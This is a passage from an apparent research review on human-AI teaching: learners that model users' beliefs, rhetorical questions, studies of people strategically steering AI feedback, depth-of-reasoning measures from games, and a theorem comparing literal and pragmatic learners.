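The second study tested whether this helped people. Participants taught a robot to stack dishes and could stop and deploy it whenever they thought it was ready. It was typically ready after two to four questions. Participants stopped after around six with the combined robot, but they answered all twelve questions from the robot that asked only for information, without ever deciding that it was ready. In another task, the experimenters secretly prevented the robot from learning which cup to pick up. Participants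 noticed this with the combined robot but were unsure whether the other robot had learned anything.

The combined robot's advantage came from choosing questions with a model of how people interpret them. It had no extra way to tell people things, because both robots communicated only through the movements in their questions. However, the model was the same for everyone, and the robot never checked what a particular person believed. With ten people per study, the size of the benefit is also uncertain.

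This robot chooses questions with the user's beliefs in mind but takes the answers literally, so it does only half of what a level 4 learner can do. Other researchers have built the other half. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) models a person who chooses actions partly to teach a robot, and a robot that interprets those actions accordingly. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a robot helper with a hierarchy that matches levels 1 to 4, so it interprets its user's actions as those of someone who anticipates how a literal learner will react. Both works cover interpreting what people do in a shared task, not choosing questions.

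### Rhetorical questions

A level 5 user has to work out which questions are meant to get information and which to give it. Keurulainen and colleagues propose that the user compares the two explanations with a Bayes factor, the ratio of how probable the question is under each:

BF(x) = Σ b(p)·P₂(x | p) / Σ b(p)·P₄(x | p)

Both sums run over the beliefs p that the learner might hold, each weighted by the probability the user assigns to it. P₂ is the probability that a level 2 learner with belief p would ask x, and P₄ is the same probability for a level 4 learner. The question is more likely to be literal (the learner wants the answer) if the ratio is above 1, and more likely to be rhetorical (the learner wants to convey something) if it is below 1.

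Suppose a level 4 site always asks the most revealing question, which is about €1 million if it has almost settled on a price and "used or luxury?" if it is undecided. A buyer who considers these two beliefs equally likely expects a level 4 site to ask about €1 million half the time. A level 2 site would ask this 21% of the time if it had almost settled and 9% if it were undecided, or 15% on average. The Bayes factor for the €1 million question is therefore 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3, which favours the rhetorical explanation by more than three to one. For "used or luxury?" it is 0.56 / 0.5 = 1.1, so that question is almost no evidence either way.

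The question about €1 million seems rhetorical because the answer is obvious whatever the site believes, so no site would need the answer. A question doesn't seem rhetorical just because its answer is obvious to the user. Someone looking for a €10,000 car can easily answer "used or luxury?", but an undecided site needs the answer.

A buyer who can recognise a rhetorical question also learns more from it. The level 3 buyer in the table, who assumes that every question is literal, puts the probability that the site has almost settled at 69%. A level 5 buyer who considers level 2 and level 4 sites equally likely puts it at 93%, because a level 4 site would ask about €1 million only if it had almost settled.

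A level 6 learner can exploit this by asking such a question on purpose. In the example, a site that expects a level 5 buyer should ask about €1 million whenever λ is above 0.7, while a level 4 site should ask only when λ is above 2.1. The level 6 site gains just as little from the answer, but it can count on being understood.

The trick could easily backfire with other users. Someone who expects the options to resemble what the site has learned would see €10,000 next to €1 million and conclude that the site has not learned what they want. Nobody has tested how often this would happen, because levels 5 and 6 of this scheme have not been implemented. Keurulainen and colleagues give the Bayes factor as an equation and describe the level 6 learner only in words.

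### A learner that models its teacher's mistakes

The card-sorting study by Callaghan and colleagues is the most thorough test of a learner that tracks the user's picture of it, but it involves statements instead of questions. Every card has a colour, a fill, a number and a shape, each with three possible values. The sorting rule uses only one of these features, assigning one value to the first bin and another to the second. Cards with the third value can go in either bin. There are 24 possible rules.

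The teacher sorts one card at a time, and after each card the learner makes a statement about what it believes. The teacher tries to end the session when certain that the learner knows the rule, but the session continues if the learner doesn't know it yet.

The third value makes the rule easy to teach badly. Suppose red cards go in the first bin, blue cards in the second and green cards in either. A teacher who sorts only red and blue cards can never rule out a different rule, in which green cards go in the second bin and blue cards in either. To rule it out, the teacher has to put a green card in the first bin. But a teacher who relies on the representativeness heuristic neglects green cards because they are untypical.

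The learner's model pairs each possible rule with a model of the teacher, including the teacher's beliefs about the learner. The representativeness heuristic distorts what this teacher expects the learner to infer from a card, and confirmation bias distorts what the teacher infers from the learner's statements. The model represents both biases with the same adjustment, which makes an inference depend partly on how similar the card or statement is to the rule. The learner detects the biases by giving more probability to versions of the teacher that would have played the cards it sees. It tracks these beliefs without solving the full planning problem.

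By default, the learner makes a confidence statement. It picks a feature of the rule that would give it a lot of information if resolved, and says how sure it is about that feature by starting with "I know", "I think" or "I'm unsure if". For example, it might say it is unsure whether the rule is about colour.

The learner adds an understanding statement when it detects that the teacher probably has a wrong idea of what it believes. It compares the probability it assigns to a feature with its estimate of what the teacher thinks that probability is. It weights the gap by how likely each model of the teacher is, and adds the statement if the result exceeds a threshold that Callaghan and colleagues chose by experiment. For example, the learner might say that the teacher seems to want it to know that the rule is about shape, but that the rule could still be about fill. A teacher who thought the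 learner had already settled on shape then knows to rule out fill.

The idea comes from a proposal by Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2025), *Second-order Theory of Mind for Human Teachers and Robot Learners*, which described a similar card game and the three expressions of confidence. It explained teachers' errors more generally, by how rationally they interpret the learner and how rational they think it is. A teacher who thinks the learner is irrational might ignore what it says and play the cards in a fixed order. The proposal included plans for simulations and a user study but no results. The 2026 study replaced general irrationality with the two specific biases and added the understanding statements.

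### What the card-sorting study found

Callaghan and colleagues recruited 35 people and excluded three who misunderstood the task and two whose software malfunctioned, leaving 30 for analysis. Each participant taught three learners, in balanced order, and could earn a bonus of up to one dollar per session by stopping as soon as the learner knew the rule.

One of the three learners was the belief-modelling learner described above. The other two did not model the teacher's beliefs and could make only confidence statements. They sometimes made two at once so that they would not say less than the first. The matched learner did this whenever the belief-modelling learner would have made two statements, and the random learner did it at random times.

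The main measure was how informative each card was, as a fraction of what the best possible card would have achieved at that point.

| Measure | Belief-modelling learner compared with the other two |
|---|---|
| Informativeness of cards after one statement | Higher than random (t(29) = 3.85, p < 0.001); no significant difference from matched reported |
| Informativeness of cards after two statements | Higher than matched (t(29) = 3.32, p < 0.003) and random (t(29) = 3.20, p < 0.003) |
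| Rated usefulness of feedback | 3.62 on average, against 3.14 for each of the others (p < 0.005 for both) |
| Cards needed to finish successfully | Marginal overall (p < 0.082); fewer than matched (p < 0.044) |
| Premature attempts to finish | Marginal overall (p < 0.10) |
| Cards played after the learner knew the rule | No significant difference |
| Time per card and per session | No significant difference |
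| Teachers' confidence | No significant difference |

The comparison with the matched learner after two statements best separates the two possible causes of the gain. Both learners made two statements, at moments chosen by the same model, so the difference must come from what they said. This supports the view that modelling the teacher's beliefs helps beyond the effect of telling the teacher more.

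It doesn't fully settle the matter, because an understanding statement also differs in form, naming both the possibility the teacher seems to have in mind and an alternative that is still open. A learner with no model of the teacher's beliefs could also name two open possibilities, and that might be enough to remind people to rule one out. The study did not include such a learner.

Timing also seems to matter. Single statements were confidence statements for all three learners. After them, people chose more informative cards with the matched learner than with the random one (p < 0.025). The matched learner had no beliefs about the teacher, but it used the same timing as the model that did.

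Better cards saved participants little effort. The reduction in the number of cards is weak evidence of saved effort, since the overall test was not statistically significant, and sessions were not measurably shorter. Callaghan and colleagues think the task was too simple, because participants often found a good strategy whichever learner they were teaching. Many participants wrote that the learners were equally easy to teach or that they couldn't tell them apart. People seem to have taught the belief-modelling learner better without noticing.

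### Explaining more

A learner can also correct the user's picture of it by explaining itself, without working out what the user currently believes. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) tested this with a game in which a person commands three robot scouts on a map with hidden bombs. The scouts have to find a safe path, and on the way they can save time, investigate suspicious devices, explore or collect resources. Only the commander knows how important each goal is. The scouts propose moves and infer the priorities from which proposals the commander accepts or rejects.

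The scouts interpret the commander's responses pragmatically, assuming that the commander tends to choose ones that will bring their estimate closer to the truth. To reveal their current estimate to the commander, they propose the plan that it implies is best. If all three ignore the suspicious devices, the commander can see that they underestimate how much those matter. Yuan and colleagues decided against choosing proposals for information gain, because the most informative proposal is usually the one the scouts are least sure about, and proposing it could make them seem unreliable to the commander.

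Yuan and colleagues analysed data from 135 participants in three equal groups. One group saw only the proposals, another also got a one-sentence explanation of each, and the third got a fuller account of benefits and drawbacks and of how the scouts' estimate was changing. By the end, the rank correlation between the scouts' estimate and the true priorities was about 0.2 with proposals only, 0.4 with brief explanations and 0.5 with full ones (1 would be perfect agreement). Both kinds of explanation did significantly better than none but did not differ significantly from each other.

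All three groups played with the same scouts, which used the same model of the user, so the measured gain came from telling people more. The study can't show whether the model itself helped, since no group played with scouts that lacked it.

People who saw only proposals also got no better at judging what the scouts believed, even though the scouts had chosen proposals that reflected their beliefs. Habibian and colleagues found that participants could understand a robot from its questions alone, but their robot chose its questions using a model of how people would interpret them, and its tasks involved only a few features. In the scout game, people had to work out four priorities from the routes of three robots on a map with 400 squares.

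Full explanations gave people a more accurate idea of the scouts' estimate than brief ones did, but the scouts learned no more from people's responses. Games took about 32 minutes on average with full explanations, 22 with brief ones and 21 with none. Explanations did not affect people's trust in the scouts.

In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a robot looks for features that vary widely across a person's demonstrations, since people keep the features they are optimising fairly constant. It says in words which features it is unsure about and asks for demonstrations that address them. It recovered people's preferences significantly better than a robot that asked at random. This improvement doesn't depend on modelling what people believe about the robot, because the robot chooses its requests based on how much features vary in their demonstrations. The improvement could come from better requests,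 the explanations or both.

### Finding out what the user believes

One way to avoid guessing at the user's picture is to ask for it. Richter, Wersing and Vollmer (2025), in *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch*, had 150 people teach a virtual robot the concepts for a puzzle by showing it three tokens at a time. Participants wrote down what they intended to teach in each round, and a language model matched this to the list of concepts. The mismatch score for a round is

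S = 1 − (concepts learned that the teacher intended) / (all concepts learned)

and it is 1 if the robot learned nothing. Suppose someone wants to teach the robot about large tokens but shows it three small ones. The robot learns "small", so the score is 1 and the feedback is negative. Feedback that reported only whether the robot had learned something would have been positive, and might have encouraged the mistake.

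People who got feedback based on this score, averaged over the rounds so far, taught the robot 81% of what it needed to know, compared with 73% for people told only whether the last round had taught it anything and 68% for people given no feedback. The advantage over no feedback is clear (p = 0.003). The advantage over simple feedback is significant only in the one-sided test that Richter and colleagues used, and a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.10. If the advantage over simple feedback is real, it probably comes from taking the teacher's intention into account, since both groups received feedback after every round. A separate "supervisor" calculated the feedback, so the robot itself modelled nobody's beliefs, and participants who received this feedback did not feel they understood the robot any better.

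Asking people to write down their intentions every time would be tedious outside an experiment, so inferring their picture of the AI from what they do would be useful. Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, tried this with 102 people who moved a character past a virtual robot on a grid. The robot stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the character. Participants knew in advance which it would do, so the researchers knew what each participant believed about it.

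On the 92 participants not used for tuning, the method identified the right belief from people's moves 45.2% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. It mostly confused beliefs that call for similar behaviour. For example, people can safely pass close to a robot whether it is standing still or heading for a known goal. Taking people's beliefs into account did not help the method work out where they were going. Brooks and Szafir suggest that a robot could use such inferences to find and correct people's mistakes about it, but their robot did not attempt this, so the study provides no evidence that correction helps.

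A learner's visible behavior may also give people the wrong picture from the start. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) is a preliminary review of 20 papers on teaching robots, including some in which the robot did not learn from the teaching. In those studies, scripted movements, gaze and quick reactions were enough to make people think the robot was adapting, and they exaggerated their actions and changed their timing to help it. Designers who add signals of understanding therefore have to make sure that the signals match what the learner has learned, since people may respond to them whether or not they are accurate.

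## Measuring which level people reach

A literal user gives the same answers whether or not an AI is learning from them, and regardless of what the AI has already learned. Researchers can test this by telling some people that an AI is learning from their answers, or by changing what it seems to have learned, and checking whether the answers change. Answers changed in several experiments since 2017. It is harder to establish how many steps people reason beyond the literal answer, and most estimates come from games without AI.

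### Do people answer differently when an AI is learning?

Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020), in *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, had 21 people help an AI find the highest point of a curve that only the participants could see. On each turn the AI picked a position, and the participant used a slider to give a height for the curve there. The screen also showed the AI's current estimate of the curve and how uncertain it was about each part.

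A literal user would have moved the slider to the curve, which marked the true height. On a scale from 0 (the true height) to 100 (the largest error the screen allowed), the participants' answers were off by 19.7 on average. These errors helped the AI find higher points than it found with the true heights (p < 0.001), and the improvement grew from turn to turn (p = 0.031). Careless errors are unlikely to have had this effect. Only two participants' answers led to worse results than the true heights. One participant had not understood the task, and the other had sometimes answered at random to see how the system would react.

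*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) kept the question the same and changed what the learner had done before. Participants trained a virtual dog to take the shortest route to a yellow square without stepping on green ones. They rated each step on a slider from punishment (−50) to reward (50). In the first two rounds, one group's dog walked through the green, another's took a detour around it, and a third's took the best route. In the last round, every dog took the detour. On average, participants rated its first step 9.8 if their dog had previously walked through the green, −18.3 if it had always taken the detour, and −10.8 if it had previously taken the best route.

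MacGlashan and colleagues propose that such feedback follows the advantage function,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in situation s and V(s) is the value of what the learner usually does there. A step then earns a reward if it improves on the dog's habits, which fits the difference between the bad dog and the good one. It fits the middle group less well. A dog that always takes the detour gets neither better nor worse by taking it again, so its rating should be about zero, but people rated it significantly below zero. Perhaps it annoyed them that two rounds of training had changed nothing. (The researchers had fixed the dog's moves in advance.) In any case, comparing a step with what the dog did earlier takes memory, but it doesn't take any beliefs about what the dog believes.

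People will also give up money to influence an AI. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The 213 participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10. About half knew their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. This group rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other participants did (p = 0.01), and about as many of the fair ones. In a second experiment, some people trained an AI that only others would meet. They rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained an AI they would meet themselves, and more often than people who trained nothing (p < 0.001). The sacrifice was small, since participants received only 5% of their earnings from one random round, so rejecting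 an unfair offer could cost them at most 15 cents.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same result. They also invited participants back and told them that their choices would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained an AI before still rejected more unfair offers than those who had not. So people can keep giving answers meant to train an AI even after being told that their answers no longer do so.

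*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to an everyday setting. It analyses how 657 people used a music player built for the study. The songs came in random order, so only the instructions differed. Some participants were told that the algorithm relied particularly on likes and dislikes, others that it relied on how long they listened, and the rest were told nothing about it. Separately, half of all participants expected personal recommendations at the end, while the other half thought the study was about the tastes of the general population.

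People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, and people who thought listening time mattered rated 6.4. Those who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs than those who didn't, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds, and spent less time on each song. The effect of expecting recommendations was larger for people who often used music services (4.7 more ratings) than for those who rarely did (1.5 more). Participants over 35 also adapted, although Cen and colleagues had expected mainly younger participants to do so.

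Cen and colleagues argue that people were not simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted, because those who expected recommendations also used controls that the instructions never mentioned, such as the pause button. However, telling people how the algorithm worked had about the same effect whether or not they expected recommendations, which surprised the researchers too. If people were adapting to the algorithm to get better recommendations, the explanation should have had more effect on those who expected some. Some participants may have wanted to help the study, or just used the button that the instructions pointed out.

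### Wanting to influence the AI and knowing how

To influence an AI successfully, a user has to know how it uses their answers and often what it already believes. Most of these experiments show that people want to influence an AI, but provide little evidence of whether they understand it.

Treiman and colleagues did not tell participants in their 2023 study how the AI would learn. It might have learned to make fair offers, to earn as much as possible for itself or to leave the other player with as little as possible, and the best way to train it would differ in each case. The music listeners got an idea of the algorithm from the instructions, but because the songs were random, they could not infer from them what the algorithm had concluded so far. They could adjust how they communicated, but they had no specific false belief to correct. Giving more likes can also be honest, since someone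 who rates twice as many songs may like every one they give a thumbs-up.

In *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) tried to separate planning from habit by having participants train an AI to respond to offers instead of making them. Participants again received offers themselves, and the AI would later respond to offers from either them or other people. Those who would later make offers to the AI could earn the most by accepting unfair ones, which would bring in money now and teach the AI to accept unfair offers later. Participants rejected unfair offers, and Treiman and colleagues conclude that people relied more on intuition than on deliberation.

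That conclusion holds only if participants mainly wanted money. Someone who wants AI systems to insist on fairness should reject unfair offers here too, however long they deliberate. The researchers had not asked about motives in the earlier experiments, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024). Wouter Kool, one of the three researchers, suggested there that participants may not have been thinking about future consequences at all.

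The curve task is the best evidence that people can steer an AI well, because its participants improved the outcome. However, they could see a display of the AI's beliefs, and in a small pilot without it, Colella and colleagues found that people were much less able to steer. Participants who already knew the type of model the AI used didn't score higher overall, though they seem to have needed fewer turns (p = 0.042). Even in this task, people may have followed a simple rule, such as exaggerating the height near the peak and understating it elsewhere, without working out what the AI would believe next.

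### Depth of reasoning in games

Economists have measured depth of reasoning mostly with guessing games, like the one won by whoever guesses closest to two thirds of the average guess. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, Nagel (1995) had groups of 15 to 18 people play such games for four rounds, with a prize of about $13 per round. When the target was half or two thirds of the average, almost half of the first choices were close to those of a step 1 or step 2 player. Across all versions, only 6% to 10% were at step 3 or higher.

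Over the four rounds people chose lower and lower numbers, but the most common depth of reasoning was step 2 in every round. The numbers could fall without deeper reasoning because, after the first round, everyone knew the previous average and could start from there instead of from 50. Nagel measured the depth of each choice from that new starting point.

Stahl and Wilson's *On Players' Models of Other Players* (1995) used games in which each player has three options. It described five types of player, who differ in their model of the others and in how well they find the best option given that model. Nagel reports that an earlier study by Stahl and Wilson found that people reasoned one or two steps deep or played the equilibrium.

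The cognitive hierarchy model gives similar figures. Camerer and colleagues estimated the average number of steps in 24 data sets from guessing games, and the median estimate was 1.61. Averages between 1 and 2 explained the results of nearly 100 games of various kinds. With an average of 1.5, the Poisson distribution puts 22% of people at step 0, 33% at step 1, 25% at step 2 and 19% at higher steps.

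That 19% is about twice Nagel's share, partly because a step means something different in each model. A step 3 player in the cognitive hierarchy picks 24 in the two-thirds game, which Nagel would count as step 2. Measured depth therefore always depends on the model used.

Reference games are closer to teaching, because both players want the listener to understand. Suppose Ann is wearing a hat and glasses, Ben is wearing glasses and a scarf, and Carl is wearing only a scarf. A speaker may use one word to pick out one of them. If the word is "scarf", Carl is the better guess, since a speaker who meant Ben could have said "glasses" instead. If the word is "glasses", this reasoning doesn't help, because Ann and Ben can each be described in two ways. The listener has to realise that a helpful speaker who meant Ann would have said "hat", so the speaker must mean Ben. A literal learner (level 2)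 can solve the first case but not the second, which takes a pragmatic learner (level 4).

Franke and Degen (2016), in *Reasoning in Reference Games*, gave people repeated trials of both kinds. The listeners fell into three groups, which matched the predictions for someone who solves neither kind, only the easier kind, or both. In a talk on this work, Franke (2015) reported that a model with a single type of player predicted individual behaviour very poorly, and asked whether other models that fit averages well have the same weakness. A designer's user model can therefore predict the average answer correctly while being wrong about most individual users.

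There is less evidence from people working with an AI that also reasons at some level. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, paired people with AI partners in a rescue game where a medic and a firefighter each choose which of two rooms to search. One AI ignored its partner. The other assumed its partner ignored it, predicted the partner's choice and responded to that prediction. In simulations, pairs one level apart did best. With 194 people, however, the average score was 0.64 with the predicting AI and 0.65 with the AI that ignored its partner. Random choices earned 0.54 and an optimal partner 0.86.

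Seow and colleagues ensured that people were at the level the AI assumed by hiding the AI's choices from them. The AI still predicted at most 65% of their choices correctly, because its model of how people learn from experience was inaccurate. When the researchers later fitted the model to each person, the figure rose to 80%, which restored part of the expected advantage in simulations. So knowing a user's level helps little if the model of behaviour at that level is poor.

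### Why depth in games may not carry over to teaching

For several reasons, these figures can't be reliably converted into the levels of user described earlier. Step 2 roughly corresponds to a strategic user, so with a direct conversion, an average of 1.5 steps would make 44% of people strategic or deeper, and only about 7% would reach level 5.

In a guessing game, the best choice is exactly one step ahead of the other players. A player who could reason through ten steps but expects the others to choose at random should pick 33, the same number as someone who can reason through only one. A player's choice therefore reflects what they expect of the others as much as what they are capable of. Likewise, a car buyer might answer literally because the site seems too simple to be worth steering, but steer a system that seems cleverer.

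A competitor also gains by being hard to predict, whereas a teacher gains by being understood and can rely on the learner to cooperate. People have practised making themselves understood all their lives in conversation, but few have practised guessing two thirds of an average. Competition and teaching may also draw on different abilities. Camerer and colleagues cite evidence that people with better working memory are modestly more likely to rule out bad strategies step by step. In a dissertation on reference games, Mayn found that logical reasoning and theory of mind predicted performance, but working memory did not.

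Alaoui and Penta point out that the depth people reach may also depend on what they stand to gain. If so, a person might think carefully about what a mortgage adviser's software has inferred, but not at all about what a music player has inferred.

Levels measured in games could therefore be too low or too high for people teaching an AI. People could reason at a higher level when teaching because they are familiar with conversation. But they could also reason at a lower level because they have less information. Players learn the rules of a game and, in Nagel's experiment, everyone's past choices, while most AI systems don't show users how they learn or what they have learned.

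### Estimating one user's level

Since people differ, a designer may want to estimate the level of a particular user. The method is Bayes' rule again, now with the level as the unknown. The odds that a user is strategic rather than literal are

odds after the answers = prior odds × Π P_strategic(yᵢ | xᵢ, hᵢ, θ) / P_literal(yᵢ | xᵢ, θ)

where hᵢ is everything that happened before question i. Each answer multiplies the odds by the ratio of its probabilities under the two user models.

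In the earlier example, a literal user says yes with probability 0.40, and a strategic user, who plans one step ahead, says yes with probability 0.92 (0.924 before rounding). If a user says yes to five such questions, each answer multiplies the odds that the user is strategic by 0.924 / 0.40 = 2.31, and all five multiply them by 2.31⁵, or about 66. If 10% of users are strategic, the odds rise from 1 to 9 before the answers to 66 to 9 after them, which is a probability of 88%.

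A single "no" shifts the estimate much more than a "yes" does, because strategic users rarely answer "no" here. It divides the odds that the user is strategic by 0.60 / 0.076 = 7.9. Four yeses and one no would raise the probability from 10% to just 29%. With these numbers, a strategic user would have to give about eight answers on average to raise the estimate from 10% to 95%.

The calculation assumes that the designer knows what the user wants. Researchers can easily arrange this in an experiment by assigning each participant a target, as Peltola and colleagues did with words. In use, θ is unknown. Suppose again that A and B are equally likely, and that under B a literal user says yes to each question with probability 0.60 and a planning user with probability 0.076. The first "yes" is then no evidence about the level, because both kinds of user give it half the time. Later ones are evidence,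 because a planning user's answers agree with each other more often. After five yeses, the odds that the user is a planning user have risen by a factor of 7.7, compared with 66 when θ is known, and the probability is 46%.

A question helps identify a person's level only if the two user models predict different answers to it. The expected information gain formula can select useful questions if the level replaces θ. Varying the questions also helps, because a pattern of answers across different problems identifies a way of reasoning better than one repeated choice does. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, recorded each participant's first responses to 16 different games.

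### What else could produce the same answers

Five yeses favour the strategic model over the literal one. But a user who says yes to everything would be certain to give five yeses, so the same answers favour a model of that user over the strategic model by about 1.5 to 1. Researchers can distinguish these two models by asking questions to which a strategic user would say no.

The result also depends on β, which sets how consistently strategic users pick the better answer. The 0.924 assumes β = 5. With β = 1, a strategic user says yes only 62% of the time, and five yeses raise the odds that the user is strategic by a factor of 9 instead of 66. A designer who overestimates β will be too quick to conclude that someone is strategic, and too quick to rule it out after a single "no".

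A strategic user who is wrong about the AI is harder to detect. If the visitor who wants to spend €25,000 wrongly thinks that the site takes them for a luxury buyer, they will click on the €20,000 car, which a literal user would also be more likely to choose. So the learner will probably count the click as literal, even though the visitor is steering.

Such pictures can easily go out of date. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed data from 240 people who each worked with an AI on 30 tasks. After every task, participants learned whether the AI had been right and rated how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of cases the rating didn't change. Biswas and colleagues caution that people may have changed their minds too slightly to report it. The ratings were also only about the AI's accuracy, and people may find it easier or harder to keep track of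 what an AI believes about them.

People's goals other than teaching also complicate measurement. Some music listeners surveyed by Cen and colleagues said that they ignore things they like on their own platforms so that they don't get too much of the same. They act on beliefs about the algorithm, but a model that assumes they are teaching would wrongly classify their silence as dislike. Participants in the ultimatum game may have been teaching the AI how people ought to behave instead of what they would normally accept.

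Finally, users change level over time. They may start out answering literally and begin to steer once they discover how the system reacts, or they may tire of steering and stop. Multiplying the ratios for all the answers assumes that the level stays the same, so an estimate over a long period may not describe the user at any point in it. Giving recent answers more weight helps but makes the estimate noisier. A change in someone's answers doesn't prove a change in level, though. In Nagel's game, the choices moved every round while the most common depth stayed the same.

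### An experiment that separates the levels

Researchers could rule out most of these explanations by planting a false belief in the learner and seeing whether people try to correct it. On the car site, they could ask every participant to play a buyer who wants to spend €25,000. The site would be 90% sure that buyers in one group want a car at €20,000 or less, and 90% sure that buyers in the other want one at €35,000 or more. It would state this belief on the screen and show a few matching cars. It would then ask both groups whether they prefer a car at €20,000 or one at €35,000.

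A literal buyer picks the more expensive car 38% of the time in both groups. A strategic buyer picks whichever car would correct the site's guess. If β is 10 in the strategic teaching formula, this buyer picks the more expensive car 75% of the time when the guess is too low and 10% when it is too high. People who always prefer the more expensive car, or who click at random, also pick it equally often in both groups.

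Another possible explanation is that a €35,000 car looks more attractive after several old hatchbacks, much as the detour looked better to people whose dog had been walking through the green. To rule this out, the experiment needs two further groups who see the same screens but know that the site has stopped learning. A strategic buyer has no reason to steer such a site and would answer literally, but the contrast with the hatchbacks would be as strong as before. The table shows how often each kind of person would pick the more expensive car, with illustrative figures for the contrast effect.

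| | Guess too low, still learning | Guess too high, still learning | Guess too low, learning over | Guess too high, learning over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literal buyer | 38% | 38% | 38% | 38% |
| Strategic buyer | 75% | 10% | 38% | 38% |
| Buyer swayed by contrast | 50% | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| Buyer who clicks at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Each condition needs different people, because people who have trained an AI may keep their training habits afterwards, as in the ultimatum game. The groups also need to be fairly large. If one buyer in five is strategic and the rest are literal, the first two groups would differ by only 13 percentage points. Detecting that difference reliably with one answer per person would take about 220 people per group.

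Group averages can't show whether a few people steer a lot or many people steer a little. To find out, each participant would have to teach several learners, some whose guess is too low and some whose guess is too high. A strategic buyer switches from the more expensive car to the cheaper one between two such learners 68% of the time, and a literal buyer does so 24% of the time, so each such switch raises the odds that the buyer is strategic by a factor of 2.9. People who always prefer the more expensive car never switch.

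Researchers would learn more if participants chose their own examples. They could then measure how often people include a price near the planted belief, as Keurulainen and colleagues' simulated user did after detecting the site's false belief.

Another variation separates wanting to influence the AI from knowing what it believes. Some participants would see the site's estimate on the screen, and others would have to infer it from the questions. If people correct the false belief only when they can see it, they are willing to steer the AI but can't infer its beliefs from its questions, as the pilot by Colella and colleagues suggests. Asking participants what they think the site believes would show where their inference fails.

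To distinguish level 3 buyers from level 5 buyers, researchers need a question that a site would ask only to convey something, such as whether the buyer would rather spend €10,000 or €1 million. Both kinds of buyer give the same obvious answer, but a level 5 buyer should then be more confident that the site has almost settled on a price. Researchers would therefore have to ask participants what they now think the site believes.

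## Choosing a level when the guess may be wrong

Experiments can show what share of people steer an AI, but they can't show the next user's level. A designer who must choose one user model can therefore make either of two mistakes. They can build a literal learner for a pedagogic user, meaning a strategic user who wants to teach it, or a pragmatic learner for a literal user. In 2019, Milli and Dragan asked which mistake is worse.

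### A theorem about the two mistakes

Their answer is a theorem about any game in which the user and the learner share the same payoff. As before, H₀ and H₁ are the literal and the pedagogic user, R₀ and R₁ are the literal and the pragmatic learner, and U is the payoff. Then

U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first two inequalities follow from the definitions of the levels, because R₁ is a best response to H₁ and H₁ is an improving response to R₀. The third holds because R₀ is a best response to H₀, which means R₁ can't do better with H₀ than R₀ does.

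A literal learner with a pedagogic user does at least as well as a pragmatic learner with a literal user, whatever the task. The literal learner loses nothing when its user is pedagogic, because a pedagogic user chooses answers that work for a literal learner, while a literal user doesn't adapt their answers to a pragmatic learner.

The proof also works for any two neighbouring pairs of levels, such as levels 3 and 4 against levels 5 and 6. It doesn't cover larger mistakes. A level 5 user chooses answers that work for a pragmatic learner, and these may confuse a literal one.

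The theorem assumes that the learner responds as well as possible to the user it expects, and that the pedagogic user does at least as well with a literal learner as a literal user would. People who steer an AI for some other purpose can violate the assumption about users. In the earlier example with the possibilities A and B, the planning user cares about the next item, not what the learner infers. If the payoff is the learner's chance of guessing correctly between A and B, a learner that takes the planning user literally is right only 8% of the time, while a learner that expects planning is right 40% of the time with a literal user, so the pragmatic learner's mistake does less harm here. Users who want to teach but are wrong about what the AI believes could also violate the assumption.

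### Payoffs in the grass example

The theorem ranks the pairs but doesn't show how far apart they are. The first two levels of the lawn story give a rough idea. When walking on the grass is allowed, a literal user takes the pavement half the time and a pedagogic user a quarter of the time. After seeing the user take the pavement, a learner that assumes a literal user gives "forbidden" a probability of 2/3, and one that assumes a pedagogic user gives it 4/5.

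Let the payoff be the natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gives to the truth. It is 0 for a learner that is certain and right, and falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. For a literal learner with a literal user, the average is

½ · ln(2/3) + ¼ · ln(1/3) + ¼ · ln(1) = −0.477

The terms stand for a user who is not allowed to walk on the grass, one who is allowed to but takes the pavement, and one who walks on the grass. The table gives all four pairs. The number in brackets is the fixed probability that would earn the same score.

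| | Literal user | Pedagogic user |
|---|---|---|
| Literal learner | −0.477 (62%) | −0.340 (71%) |
| Pragmatic learner | −0.514 (60%) | −0.313 (73%) |

The ranking matches the theorem. It depends on scoring learners by the logarithm of the probability they give to the truth, because a learner scored this way does best by stating exactly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives. If the score were the average probability given to the truth, a learner could gain by stating more extreme probabilities, so Bayes' rule would no longer be a best response. With a literal user, the pragmatic learner would then score 70% and the literal learner 67%.

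A designer can't choose the user, so the useful comparisons are within each column. With a pedagogic user, the pragmatic learner gains 0.0273 over the literal one. With a literal user, it loses 0.0365. If s is the share of pedagogic users, the pragmatic learner pays only when

s · 0.0273 > (1 − s) · 0.0365

which means when more than about 57% of users are pedagogic.

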